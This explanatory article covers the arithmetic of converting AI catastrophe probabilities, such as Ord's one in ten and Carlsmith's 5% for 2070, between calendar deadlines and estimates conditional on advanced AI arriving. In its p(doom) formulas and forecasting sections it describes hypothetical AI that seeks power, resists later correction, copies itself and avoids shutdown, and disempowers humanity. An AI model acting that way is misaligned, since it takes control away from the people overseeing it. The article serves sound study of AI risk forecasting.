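# Converting AI catastrophe probabilities between calendar deadlines and conditions on the arrival of advanced AI

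## Two ways of stating the risk, and the arithmetic between them

Researchers, forecasters and the heads of AI companies have estimated the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. These estimates are mainly either probabilities of a catastrophe by a certain date, such as 2070 or 2100, or probabilities that one follows once a certain kind of advanced AI exists. A person who says "10%" may mean a catastrophe before 2100, one within ten years, or one that follows if somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can match people across most intellectual work. These claims fit very different views of the future, and converting one to another requires further information, above all an estimate of when the AI in question will arrive.

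### The ambiguity of "p(doom)"

Public discussion mostly uses the label "p(doom)", the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, for all such claims. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, listed four readings of it: that AI kills everyone within five to ten years; that it does so within 80 to 200 years; that people die shortly after AGI arrives; and that they die shortly after the arrival of superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability). He guessed that there were about ten more. In a footnote, he mentioned people who apply the term to any point in the indefinite future and others who include nuclear war and climate change in the total.

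A ten-year estimate depends heavily on whether large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, can lead to AGI, but that question hardly matters for an estimate that takes AGI as given. One reader of the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post described people who expect the present approach to fall short but think real AGI would be hard to align, meaning hard to give goals compatible with human welfare. Such a person can consistently give a high probability of doom before 2100 and a low one before 2030.

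Published definitions of p(doom) also differ in whether they set a deadline or are conditional on the arrival of advanced AI. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) take individual estimates of p(doom) to refer typically to human extinction within the 21st century, and use a separate symbol for extinction following the arrival of advanced AI. The Effective Altruism Forum post *quick polls on agi doom* uses P(doom) for the probability of doom given AGI.

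This makes lists of such figures hard to interpret. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI risk, lists a dozen of them, from 0% for the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio at 20% and Paul Christiano at 46%. The list is introduced with a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose mean answer, 14.4%, has a horizon of 100 years, but the individual figures have no horizon. Grey and Segerie acknowledge that many experts give no timeframe and that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe in general. A reader therefore cannot tell whether Bengio and Christiano disagree about how dangerous advanced AI would be, about when it will come, or about neither.

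*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) also mixes dated and undated estimates. Its summary table lists two survey results without a date, 18% and 5%, next to the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% "in the 21st century". According to the accompanying text, Ord's figure seems reasonable on the assumption that superintelligence has a high probability of arriving this century and is a significant source of risk.

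People also differ in what they mean by "doom." In a comment on King's post, Vladimir Nesov imagined two people who both think that AI will very probably take control away from humanity without killing everyone. One reports a 90% chance of doom and the other 5%, because only the first counts disempowerment as doom. The standard technical term, existential catastrophe, covers both human extinction and the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, so a person's estimate for it should never be lower than their estimate for extinction. Christiano, commenting on the same post, found even that term more confusing than helpful in broad debate and preferred to name extinction or AI takeover directly.

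King wanted people to stop using "p(doom)" altogether. Besides objecting to its ambiguity, he argued that explicit probabilities sound strange to most listeners and make it easy to dismiss the worry as invented numbers. He also argued that quoting one's figure had become a way to signal membership among people concerned about AI. He would name the exact class of events to listeners who understand probability and speak of risk in ordinary language to everyone else. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces a related complaint from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, that people began trading p(doom) figures just as he seemed to have persuaded them to stop trading guesses about arrival dates. Yudkowsky would rather hear what minimum policy a person thinks would prevent extinction.

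Some readers thought the ambiguity less serious. One in the Forum thread pointed to fast takeoff scenarios, in which AI improves so quickly after AGI that one system gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. The risk in the first few years after AGI is then close to the total risk, so the distinctions matter little. The reader granted that people now worry about a much wider range of scenarios. Even fast takeoff makes only some items on King's list nearly equivalent, namely "soon after AGI", "soon after superintelligence" and "at any time after AGI". A figure for the next ten years still depends on whether AGI arrives by then.

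Another participant proposed splitting p(doom) into the probability of AGI and the probability of doom given AGI. Someone else doubted that two guesses are more reliable than one. That's fair, since the split doesn't improve either guess, but it lets two people who disagree find out which of the guesses they disagree about.

### Terms

A *calendar estimate* is the probability that an AI catastrophe happens by a stated date, whether or not advanced AI arrives by then. An *arrival-conditional estimate* is the probability of an AI catastrophe given that a named kind of AI arrives, either at any time or by a stated date. The *arrival event* is the milestone this estimate assumes.

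Four arrival events recur in the literature. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), in the usual definition that Growiec and Prettner quote, matches or surpasses human cognitive capabilities across a wide range of tasks. Transformative AI (TAI) has an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution; some surveys define it by world economic growth above 15% in a year. APS systems, a term from Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), combine advanced capabilities, agentic planning (making and carrying out plans to pursue goals) and strategic awareness (a working understanding of what power over people and resources would make possible). High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the milestone in several surveys of AI researchers, arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

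Writers use these terms more loosely than these definitions suggest. Growiec and Prettner define TAI as AI that lets unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than people, which comes close to HLMI, and they set its threshold somewhat higher than AGI's. They also cite writers who hold that AGI is already here. If AGI is defined so that those writers are right, the condition "given AGI" is already met, and an estimate conditional on AGI is the same as an unconditional one.

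The *arrival distribution*, F(t), is the probability that the arrival event has happened by year t. It never falls as t grows, and it may level off below 100% for someone who thinks the event may never come. The *conditional risk*, r(a), is the probability that catastrophe eventually follows if the arrival event happens in year a. The *lag* is the time between the arrival event and the catastrophe. A *competing risk* is another event, such as a nuclear war, that could happen first and prevent the arrival event or the catastrophe.

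A *hazard rate* is the probability per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards, unlike the resulting probabilities, add up over time, and a cumulative hazard H corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−H). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of a catastrophe with a hazard of 0.01 a month. Over twelve months the hazard adds up to 0.12, so the chance of catastrophe within the year is roughly 11%. A second year at the same hazard raises the total chance to about 21%, slightly less than double, because the catastrophe can strike in the second year only if it did not strike in the first.

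Gan also takes up a distinction that the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew in 2014 between step risk and state risk. *Step risk* occurs once, during a transition, and does not increase if the transition is slower. *State risk* accumulates for as long as a condition lasts. Forecasters who regard the arrival of AGI as a dangerous step can give a single number for r(a), but those who regard life alongside AGI as a dangerous state must first say how long that state will last.

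### From arrival years to a deadline

A calendar estimate for a deadline T can be built up from the possible arrival years, one at a time.

1. The chance that the arrival event falls in a particular year a is F(a) − F(a − 1), the amount by which the arrival distribution rises in that year.
2. Multiplying by r(a) gives the chance that the AI arrives in year a and that catastrophe eventually follows.
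3. Some of those catastrophes come too late to count. If AGI arrives in 2095 and the disaster takes twenty years to unfold, a question about 2100 misses it. The product therefore needs another factor, L(T − a), the share of the eventual catastrophes that happen within T − a years of arrival.
4. Adding up these products for every arrival year up to T gives the probability of a catastrophe by T that follows the arrival event.
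5. To this one adds N(T), the probability by T of an AI catastrophe that needs no arrival event.

Put together:

**Calendar estimate for T = Σ [F(a) − F(a − 1)] × r(a) × L(T − a) + N(T)**

with the sum running over all arrival years a up to T.

People disagree about whether to keep N(T). *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that AI need not reach human level, AGI or superintelligence to become a source of existential risk. In contrast, Growiec and Prettner set the term to zero, since their model contains no existential risk from AI if TAI does not arrive. The size of N(T) depends heavily on the milestone. HLMI is a demanding milestone, and a great deal could go wrong with AI that falls short of it because it still needs human help at some tasks. With a lower threshold, more of the same catastrophes would count in the sum instead of N(T).

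A single hazard rate can give both the conditional risk and the lag. Growiec and Prettner measure time from when AI takes over the main decisions in society and let m(t) be the hazard of human extinction from then on. The probability that humanity survives to time t is M(t) = e^(−H(t)), where H(t) is the hazard accumulated up to t. This is Gan's rule with a hazard that may rise or fall. The probability that extinction ever follows is 1 − M(∞), where M(∞) is the chance of surviving indefinitely. If extinction does follow, the probability that it happens within s years of the takeover is [1 − M(s)] / [1 − M(∞)], which gives the distribution of the lag from takeover to extinction. The takeover may come some years after TAI, so a conversion that starts from the arrival of TAI has to add that delay.

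Competing risks need no separate term if F and r are forecasts of what will actually happen. A forecaster who gives a 60% chance of AGI by 2100 should already have allowed for the possibility of a war that prevents it. If the forecaster instead assumed that nothing else goes wrong first, the 60% is too high for this purpose.

### The simple product and its inverse

Published estimates seldom come with a full arrival distribution, let alone a separate risk for each arrival year. The usual shortcut gives every arrival year the same conditional risk r, treats the lag as negligible so that L is 1 throughout, and drops N(T). The yearly chances of arrival then add up to F(T), and the formula shrinks to the *simple product*:

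**Calendar estimate for T = F(T) × r**

Dividing both sides by F(T) gives the inverse:

**r = calendar estimate for T / F(T)**

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2100 and puts the risk of catastrophe given AGI at 20%. The simple product is a 12% risk of catastrophe by 2100. Now suppose an analyst knows only the 12% and wants to recover the conditional risk. Dividing by the forecaster's 60% returns 20%, but an analyst who assumes AGI is 90% likely by 2100 gets 13%, a third lower, even though the forecaster's opinion hasn't changed. The F(T) in the inverse should therefore be the forecaster's own wherever one is on record, because using anyone else's timeline blends two people's views.

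Growiec and Prettner provide a fuller version of the same calculation. They begin with p₁, the probability that TAI emerges within a set period. Then come p₂, the probability that it takes over; p₃, the probability that its goals are misaligned with human flourishing; and p₄, the probability that a TAI with good goals at the start resists later correction. Their formula is

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

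Both terms contain p₁, so dividing p(doom) by p₁ gives the risk given TAI. In one of Growiec and Prettner's illustrative scenarios, all four probabilities are 50%, and p(doom) comes to 19%. In another, TAI is certain, takeover and misalignment each have a probability of 30%, p₄ is 50%, and p(doom) comes to 20%. The two totals are almost equal, but the risk given TAI is about 38% in the first scenario and 20% in the second. Growiec and Prettner print such scenarios beside the public estimates of well-known people, warning that they chose the inputs themselves and that nobody should attribute them to the people named.

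Growiec and Prettner's formula is incomplete as an estimate of catastrophe by a deadline. The period in p₁ limits when TAI arrives, while a catastrophe by way of p₄ may come much later. They mention that an assessment needs a time horizon for the threat itself, but the product has no factor for it. The product is a calendar estimate only if any catastrophe that follows TAI happens within the same period.

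The general formula also accounts for Carlsmith's remark that his estimate for 2070 would be higher for later dates, or if it were conditioned on the development of sufficiently advanced systems. A later deadline adds arrival years to the sum and leaves more time for the lag to elapse. Conditioning on arrival removes the futures in which the AI never arrives, which include most of the futures in which AI does no lasting harm because it isn't capable enough.

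When one of the shortcut's assumptions fails, the simple product and its inverse generally go wrong in opposite directions.

| What the shortcut overlooks | Calendar estimate from F(T) × r | Conditional risk from dividing by F(T) |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe can come long after arrival | Too high | Too low |
| AI can cause catastrophe without the arrival event | Too low | Too high |
| F(T) is for an easier milestone than the one r assumes | Too high | Too low |
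| Risk falls the later the AI arrives | Too high if r describes an early arrival | An average: too low for early arrivals, too high for late ones |

In the example, the 60% chance of AGI might consist of 30% before 2050, 20% between 2050 and 2075, and 10% in the last quarter of the century. If the risk is 20% throughout, but half of the catastrophes that follow arrivals in the last period happen after 2100, the calendar estimate drops from 12% to 11%, and dividing by 60% gives about 18%. If there is no lag but the risk is lower for later arrivals, at 28%, 15% and 6% for the three periods, the contributions are 8.4, 3 and 0.6 percentage points, which add up to 12%. Dividing by 60% then gives 20%, which is the correct average for arrivals before 2100 but not the risk in any of the three periods. This average doesn't apply to AGI that arrives after 2100.

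Neither calculation corrects a mismatch in what counts as catastrophe. If the question is about existential catastrophe but the estimate covers only extinction, the answer will be too low.

### Why the inverse needs more care

Small errors in the AGI forecast have little effect on the simple product. If a forecaster puts the chance of AGI by 2100 at 60% but the true chance is 55% or 65%, a conditional risk of 20% gives a calendar risk of 11% or 13% instead of 12%. Division magnifies errors, and more so as F(T) shrinks. An error of one percentage point in the calendar estimate becomes an error of 1/F(T) points in the conditional risk, which is less than two points when F(T) is 60% and ten points when it is 10%.

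Errors in the timeline affect the result even more. A calendar estimate of 12% with F(T) at 60% and one of 2% with F(T) at 10% both imply a conditional risk of 20%. If F(T) is five points higher or lower, the 12% estimate implies between 18% and 22%, while the 2% estimate implies between 13% and 40%. The neglected term N(T) also matters more when F(T) is small. If one percentage point of each calendar estimate comes from AI that falls short of the milestone, the conditional risk is 18% in the 12% case and 10% in the 2% case.

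The choice of milestone can have the same effect, since a harder milestone has a smaller F(T). In one of the expert surveys in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, HLMI or AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, but superintelligence or TAI had only a 10% chance of arriving by 2042. With those timelines, a calendar estimate of 5% for the early 2040s corresponds to a risk of about 10% given AGI and about 50% given superintelligence. Both can be right because they are conditional on different milestones. A calendar estimate of 12% for the same date would imply a risk of 120% given superintelligence, which is impossible. Such a result usually means that the timeline and the calendar estimate came from different forecasters, or that the calendar estimate included catastrophes that do not require superintelligence. Either problem can also be present when the result is below 100%,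 but the arithmetic alone won't show it.

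## Ord's one in ten over a century, and the assumption of a constant yearly risk

In *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's long-term future, Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. He put the risk from unaligned AI, the largest contributor, at one in ten. That is a calendar estimate for a single deadline, so working out the risk by another date requires an assumption about how the risk is spread over the century.

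*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* applies Ord's 10% to the "21st century", but his figures run to 2120, twenty years longer. Rose Hadshar points out the 2120 date in a post co-written with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs forecasting studies. The paper also notes that Ord's 10% already allows for the effort people are likely to put into making AI safe. Without that effort, according to the paper, the risk would probably be far higher.

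Ord explained where the number came from in a 2020 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. He saw about a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity in the next hundred years, and an 80% chance that humanity comes through the transition still in charge of its future if they do. The remaining 20% is his estimate of the risk if advanced AI arrives, and 0.5 × 0.2 gives the one in ten. Because Ord calculated the one in ten this way, dividing it by his 50% recovers his 20% exactly.

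For the 50%, Ord cited the typical view of AI experts and surveys of the public, both at about one half. He gave less support for the 20%. He said that the people trying to align AI with human values find the work extremely difficult and are not very hopeful, and he thought it hard to justify more than an 80% chance of success. He also said he was not claiming that AI would cause extinction. A system that went badly wrong might keep people alive because they interested it, but a future under its control would still count as an existential catastrophe.

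Ord claimed little precision for these estimates. He told 80,000 Hours that someone who put the AI risk at 2% would not be all that far from his own view. In his book, he warns that the right figure for each risk could easily be three times higher or lower, which for AI gives a range of about 3% to 30%.

### Spreading the risk over the century

The simplest way to move Ord's estimate to another date is to assume the same hazard rate in every year. If h is the yearly hazard, the chance of getting through a century without catastrophe is e^(−100h). Ord's estimate makes that chance 0.9, so

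**h = −ln(0.9) / 100 = 0.105% a year**

and the risk over t years is 1 − 0.9^(t/100). That comes to about 1% in ten years, 5.1% in fifty, and 8.1% by 2100. Simply dividing 10% by a hundred would give almost the same rate, but only because the risk is small. A 90% risk over a century corresponds to a hazard of 2.3% a year, and division would give 0.9%.

Using Ord's 10% for 2100 instead of 2120 therefore overstates the risk by about two percentage points, which is small compared with the factor of three by which he says his estimate could be off. The figures for ten and fifty years are much less reliable, because a total risk of 10% by 2120 is compatible with any risk from zero to 10% by an earlier date. If Ord's 50% chance of smarter-than-human AI fell entirely between 2030 and 2070, and any catastrophe followed at once, the risk by 2070 would be the full 10%, about twice what a constant yearly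 risk gives. If the same 50% fell entirely after 2070, the risk by that year would be zero.

### Why AI risk is usually a step

A constant yearly risk suits what Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), called state risks. Asteroid impacts are the standard example, since nothing makes one more likely in 2050 than in 2040. In *How can we save the world?* (2021), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, Ord put the long-run chance of an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs at about one in a million per century. But more specific evidence can replace the long-run rate. Astronomers have searched about 99% of the sky without finding such an asteroid on a collision course, so Ord put the chance for the coming century at only about one in 150 million.

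Writers on AI usually treat its cumulative risk as rising in a single step. According to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, the risk jumps when the first superintelligent system appears and then probably stops rising, either because a catastrophe has happened or because an aligned superintelligence is powerful enough to prevent one. Ord's split also has one transition and one probability of getting through it safely.

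The weak point is the claim that a successful transition ends the danger. If many developers build advanced AI systems and each new one might be misaligned or misused, the risk keeps accumulating after the first system turns out well. Deciding whether AI is a step risk therefore requires a forecast of the world after advanced AI arrives, which a single probability for the century does not provide.

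The two treatments can give the same risk over a century but different risks over every other period. With a yearly arrival hazard of 2%, a step risk of 20% and no lag, the probability of arrival within t years is 1 − e^(−0.02t), which is 63.2% at fifty years and 86.5% at a hundred. The risk of catastrophe is a fifth of the arrival probability. The last column below shows a constant hazard fitted to the same hundred-year total.

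| Years from now | 20% step risk, 2% yearly arrival hazard | Constant catastrophe hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6% | 1.9% |
| 50 | 12.6% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 17.3% | 17.3% |
| 200 | 19.6% | 31.6% |
| 1,000 | 20.0% | 85.0% |

In the step case, the yearly hazard of catastrophe starts at 0.4% and falls to 0.17% after fifty years and 0.07% after a hundred. It falls because the longer we go without a catastrophe, the more likely it is that the AI has already arrived and done no lasting harm. The constant hazard is therefore too low for early dates and too high for late ones. The error grows quickly after the first century, because the total probability of catastrophe in the step case can never exceed 20%.

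Ord's inputs produce a smaller gap. If the AI has a constant yearly chance of arriving of about 0.7%, which adds up to 50% over a hundred years, the risk of catastrophe is 5.9% in fifty years and 8.5% by 2100. A constant yearly risk of catastrophe gives 5.1% and 8.1%. The gap is smaller because the AI has not arrived by 2120 in half of his futures, so the risk has had little time to decline.

### Forecasts for three dates

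Forecasts by the same people for several dates provide a test of the constant rate. FRI's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected such forecasts from AI experts and from superforecasters, who have records of high accuracy on short-range questions. Hadshar reports the median forecasts of extinction caused by AI, where extinction includes any fall in world population below 5,000. The superforecasters gave 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100, and the AI experts gave 0.02%, 1.1% and 3%. Both groups also forecast a wider catastrophe, in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. For the same three dates, the superforecasters' medians were 0.01%, 0.73% and 2.13%, and the experts' were 0.35%, 5% and 12%.

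The average hazard in an interval is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the survival probabilities at its start and end, divided by the number of years. For the experts' extinction forecasts between 2030 and 2050, that is ln(0.9998 / 0.989) / 20, or 0.054% a year. Counting eight years from the close of the tournament to 2030, the forecasts imply these yearly rates:

| Median forecasts | 2022–2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
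|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.00001% | 0.0015% | 0.007% |
| AI experts, extinction | 0.0025% | 0.054% | 0.039% |
| Superforecasters, wider catastrophe | 0.001% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| AI experts, wider catastrophe | 0.04% | 0.24% | 0.15% |

None of the rows shows a nearly constant yearly risk. A constant yearly risk fitted to the superforecasters' 0.38% for 2100 would give an extinction risk of 0.039% by 2030, almost 400 times their actual forecast, and 0.14% by 2050, more than four times their forecast. For the experts, the same calculation overstates the 2030 risk about sixteenfold but almost exactly matches their 1.1% for 2050, because a very low yearly risk before 2030 and a high one afterwards happen to average out. An analyst who had only the experts' 2050 and 2100 forecasts would have concluded that they believed the yearly risk was constant.

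The experts' rates rise and then fall, as they would under a step risk if the AI is most likely to arrive around the middle of the period. The superforecasters' extinction rate is still rising after 2050, although their rate for the wider catastrophe has already passed its peak. They may have expected extinction to take longer than a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, which would mean a longer lag for extinction in the general formula. Several teams in the tournament argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard logistically and that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach people in remote places.

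These rates come from subtracting medians, so the pattern they show may not match any forecaster's view. Suppose three people put the risk by 2050 at 0%, 1% and 3%, and the risk by 2100 at 4%, 1% and 3%, respectively. The median rises from 1% to 3%, which looks like two percentage points of risk after 2050. Yet two of the three see no risk in that half-century, so the median of the individual changes is zero. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) describes the tournament's figures for 2100 as estimates "on average", which makes the subtraction look safer than it is, because means can be subtracted this way if the same people answered for both dates.

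The experts' peak is also modest, and it comes from the medians of only 29 people. The low rate before 2030 is harder to dismiss, because it appears in both groups and for both outcomes, and the rate after 2030 is at least five times as high.

Changing the deadline does little to reconcile Ord's estimate with the tournament's forecasts. Moving it to 2100 lowers it to 8.1%, which is still more than twice the experts' 3% and about twenty times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Some of the remaining gap exists because Ord defines catastrophe more broadly, and no assumption about yearly rates will remove that part.

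### Renewing an old estimate

An estimate also goes out of date. In *The Precipice Revisited*, an essay published almost four years after the book, Ord remarked that the world had in effect had about five years to change, because he had to finish the text long before publication. A reader who uses the one in ten in 2026 has to decide how to account for the years that have passed without a catastrophe.

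If P(t) was the original risk by year t, and no catastrophe has happened by year s, the remaining risk up to the deadline T is

**[P(T) − P(s)] / [1 − P(s)]**

If the yearly risk is constant from 2020, Ord's 10% becomes 9.4% for the period from 2026 to 2120. For the full century from 2026 to 2126, it is 10% again. For someone who is certain of a constant rate, years without a catastrophe lower the probability for the original deadline only because less time remains.

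With a step risk it matters why the years were quiet. If the AI has not arrived by year s, the remaining risk is the updated chance of arrival multiplied by the step risk r:

**r × [F(T) − F(s)] / [1 − F(s)]**

In the example with a 2% arrival hazard and a 20% step risk, if fifty years pass without a catastrophe and the AI has still not arrived, the risk over the next fifty years is 12.6%, the same as at the start. If the AI has arrived safely, the risk is zero. An observer who cannot tell whether it has arrived should put the risk at 5.3%, because fifty years without a catastrophe make it more likely that the dangerous moment has already passed. The constant hazard gives 9.1% in all three cases. Such uncertainty about arrival is plausible, since some writers already hold that AGI is here and others think it is far off.

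The arrival distribution need not have a constant hazard either. If Ord's 50% chance of arrival were spread evenly from 2020 to 2120 and the AI had not arrived by 2070, the chance of arrival in the remaining fifty years would be a third, and the risk of catastrophe would be 6.7%. This is below the original 10% but above the 5.1% that a constant catastrophe hazard would give for the same fifty years, because ruling out early arrivals makes arrival more likely in each remaining year.

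When the yearly rate is uncertain, years without a catastrophe are also evidence that it is lower, though usually weak evidence. Suppose the 10% came from giving equal probability to no risk at all and to a steady 20% risk per century. Fifty years without a catastrophe would lower the estimate for the next hundred years only to 9.4%, because fifty such years were likely even if the 20% figure was right.

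All of these calculations hold the forecaster's other beliefs fixed, but those beliefs also change for reasons other than the passage of time. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord said that AGI could easily be more than a decade away and that AI improving itself probably wouldn't set off an intelligence explosion, a very rapid, runaway increase in capability. On his view, then, the condition of no arrival so far still holds. Renewing his 2020 estimate shows what he should have expected to believe if only time had passed. Working out his present estimate would require his current arrival distribution and his current view of the risk given arrival.

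*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) shows how much other news can matter. The FRI study, carried out in April and May 2023, brought together eleven people sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven experts worried about it. One question was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without help. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, but said it would raise their estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. The worried group would have been less worried if 2030 came without such a finding. For either group, a result like that would change the estimate more than a few quiet years would by themselves.

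### From a century to a thousand years

The same study is a severe test of extrapolation because Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years as well as 2100. By the end of the project, the sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, and the worried group's was 20%. For a broader set of bad outcomes over a thousand years, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. These outcomes were human extinction caused by AI, a 50% fall in population caused by misaligned AI, and a fall in average human well-being below 4 out of 10 because of AI misalignment, accidents or misuse.

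| | Sceptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| The same risk over 1,000 years at a constant hazard | 1.5% | 94% |
| Forecast of the broader bad outcomes over 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Assuming a constant yearly risk gives more than twice the worried experts' forecast, even though their forecast covers a wider range of disasters, so they must expect the yearly risk to fall steeply after 2100. The same assumption gives only about a twentieth of the sceptics' 30%. Some of that gap may arise because the 30% could consist largely of misery or population loss short of extinction. But the sceptics also said that they spread their probability more evenly over the thousand years, and many of them expected AI to become very powerful eventually, though not before 2100.

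The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried experts 88%, that AI able to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains would exist by 2100. They disagreed much more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives median dates of 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics. One sceptic explained that advanced AI would take longer to build than the other side thought, would then need time to become misaligned, and would take a long time again to kill everyone.

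Dividing the sceptics' 0.12% by their 90% gives a risk of 0.13% given powerful AI, but this counts only catastrophes before 2100. It is a poor estimate of the eventual risk if most of the danger comes centuries after arrival. For the worried experts, the same division gives 23%, which is a more plausible estimate of the eventual risk because they expected the danger to come early.

The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that a high risk per century makes a long future unlikely unless the risk later falls. If Ord's overall risk of one in six applied to every century, humanity would have a 16% chance of lasting ten centuries and about one chance in 80 million of lasting a hundred. Surviving the present century would then gain only about five more on average, so it is hard to claim both that the risk is high and permanent and that a vast future depends on avoiding it now.

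Ord accepts the arithmetic. He told Clearer Thinking that at a risk of one in six per century, humanity could last only about six centuries on average. Even a 1% risk would allow only about a hundred centuries, far fewer than the 2,000 humanity has already lived through. The usual reply to Thorstad is that we live in a "time of perils", a short dangerous period after which the risk drops and stays low. *Critical review of The Precipice* describes the claim that this century is exceptionally dangerous as one of the most important in Ord's book. The reply also depends on the risk falling quickly afterwards. If the risk began at one in six and halved every century, humanity would have about a 70% chance of surviving indefinitely, leaving natural disasters aside.

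The risk may not fall like that, and Ord does not assume it will. He thinks the next century will be more dangerous than this one unless people make the problem a global priority and build institutions that keep the risk low, which he expects to be difficult in a world without a central government. An aligned superintelligence that could prevent later catastrophes would also lower the risk. Treating AI as a step risk assumes such a superintelligence, so someone who rejects that assumption loses a reason to expect safer centuries and the reason to think that the danger from AI ends with a successful transition.

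## Carlsmith's estimate for 2070: recovering the risk given arrival

Ord's one in ten was the product of two numbers, so one division recovered his risk given arrival. Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, multiplied six numbers to get his estimate. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he first made public in April 2021, examines one route to catastrophe, in which people build AI systems whose objectives they fail to control, the systems seek power in pursuit of those objectives, and humanity permanently loses control of its future. He split this route into six premises and gave each a credence (a subjective probability), assuming the earlier ones are true.

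| Premise | What happens by 2070 | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
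| High-impact failures | Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and do, say, over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | This power-seeking permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result, about 5%, is a calendar estimate. The questionnaire for outside reviewers, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, also applies the deadline, "before 2070", to the catastrophe itself. Carlsmith told a Harvard audience in March 2022 that he used 2070 to remind people that they would probably live to see whether the worries were right (*Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*). He did not derive the year from a forecast, and his main arguments don't require APS systems to arrive in any particular period.

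Carlsmith's central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations seemed salient. With pessimistic inputs for every premise, the estimate rose to about 40%.

### Removing the timeline

Dividing 5.1% by the 65% for timelines gives 7.9%, and dividing it by the 52% for timelines and incentives together gives 9.9%. Neither figure is Carlsmith's "risk given AGI".

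One problem is that Carlsmith's report sets a deliberately low bar for advanced capability. A system must outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion, but it need not match people in every area. Carlsmith said he was erring on the side of including systems that might not be very threatening on their own. AGI by 2070 is therefore probably less likely than APS systems by 2070. Superforecasters who later answered both questions gave APS systems twice the probability of AGI. Dividing by the lower probability of AGI would give a higher conditional risk, provided that most of the catastrophes Carlsmith had in mind involve AGI.

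The evidence he cited for his 65% also concerns other milestones. A model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, which starts from the computing power of the human brain and extrapolates trends in machine learning, gave a probability of more than 65% for transformative AI by 2070. The median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was that the first publicly known AGI would arrive in 2038. In a 2017 survey, experts' median probability of HLMI by 2066 was over 30% or over 50%, depending on the wording. Carlsmith treated these as rough data points and thought anything below 10% for APS systems would be oddly confident.

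### Feasible, built and deployed

The timelines premise is about feasibility, so it can be true even if nobody builds an APS system, whether because governments forbid it or because more specialised systems do the same work. Carlsmith put a 20% probability on there being no strong incentives to build APS systems, in large part because he thought collections of narrow systems might handle even tasks that seem to need planning and an understanding of the wider world.

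The incentives premise brings the condition closer to actual use, but developers can face strong incentives and still hold back. They can also build APS systems without strong incentives, and Carlsmith mentioned scientific curiosity as a possible motive. The 9.9% excludes catastrophes from systems built without strong incentives.

Carlsmith's premise about high-impact failures is the first to involve APS systems in use, and it combines two events, deployment and serious harm. He gave no separate probability for deployment, but his other numbers put bounds on it. Every world with high-impact failures contains deployed APS systems, so the chance of deployment by 2070 is at least the 13.5% chance of those failures. It can hardly exceed the 65% chance that such systems are feasible. Dividing the 5.1% risk of catastrophe by each bound gives a risk by 2070, given deployment by 2070, of between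 7.9% and 38%. The true figure is probably well below 38%, which would require a trillion-dollar failure in every world where APS systems are deployed by 2070.

The choice between conditioning on feasibility and conditioning on deployment also depends on how the estimate will be used. A government deciding whether to forbid APS systems once they become feasible would want the risk given deployment, because the risk given feasibility already includes the chance that the government or somebody else prevents their use.

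Carlsmith said he would probably add a percentage point or two for catastrophes from power-seeking AI that don't exactly fit his six premises. Dividing the enlarged total by 65% gives between 9.4% and 11%. But one of his examples was a system that seeks power without qualifying as APS. Catastrophes from such systems belong in N(T), the part of a calendar estimate that needs no arrival event, and should not be included in the total divided by 65%. He did not say how much of the addition came from each example. He also left out catastrophes in which people misuse AI that does what they want.

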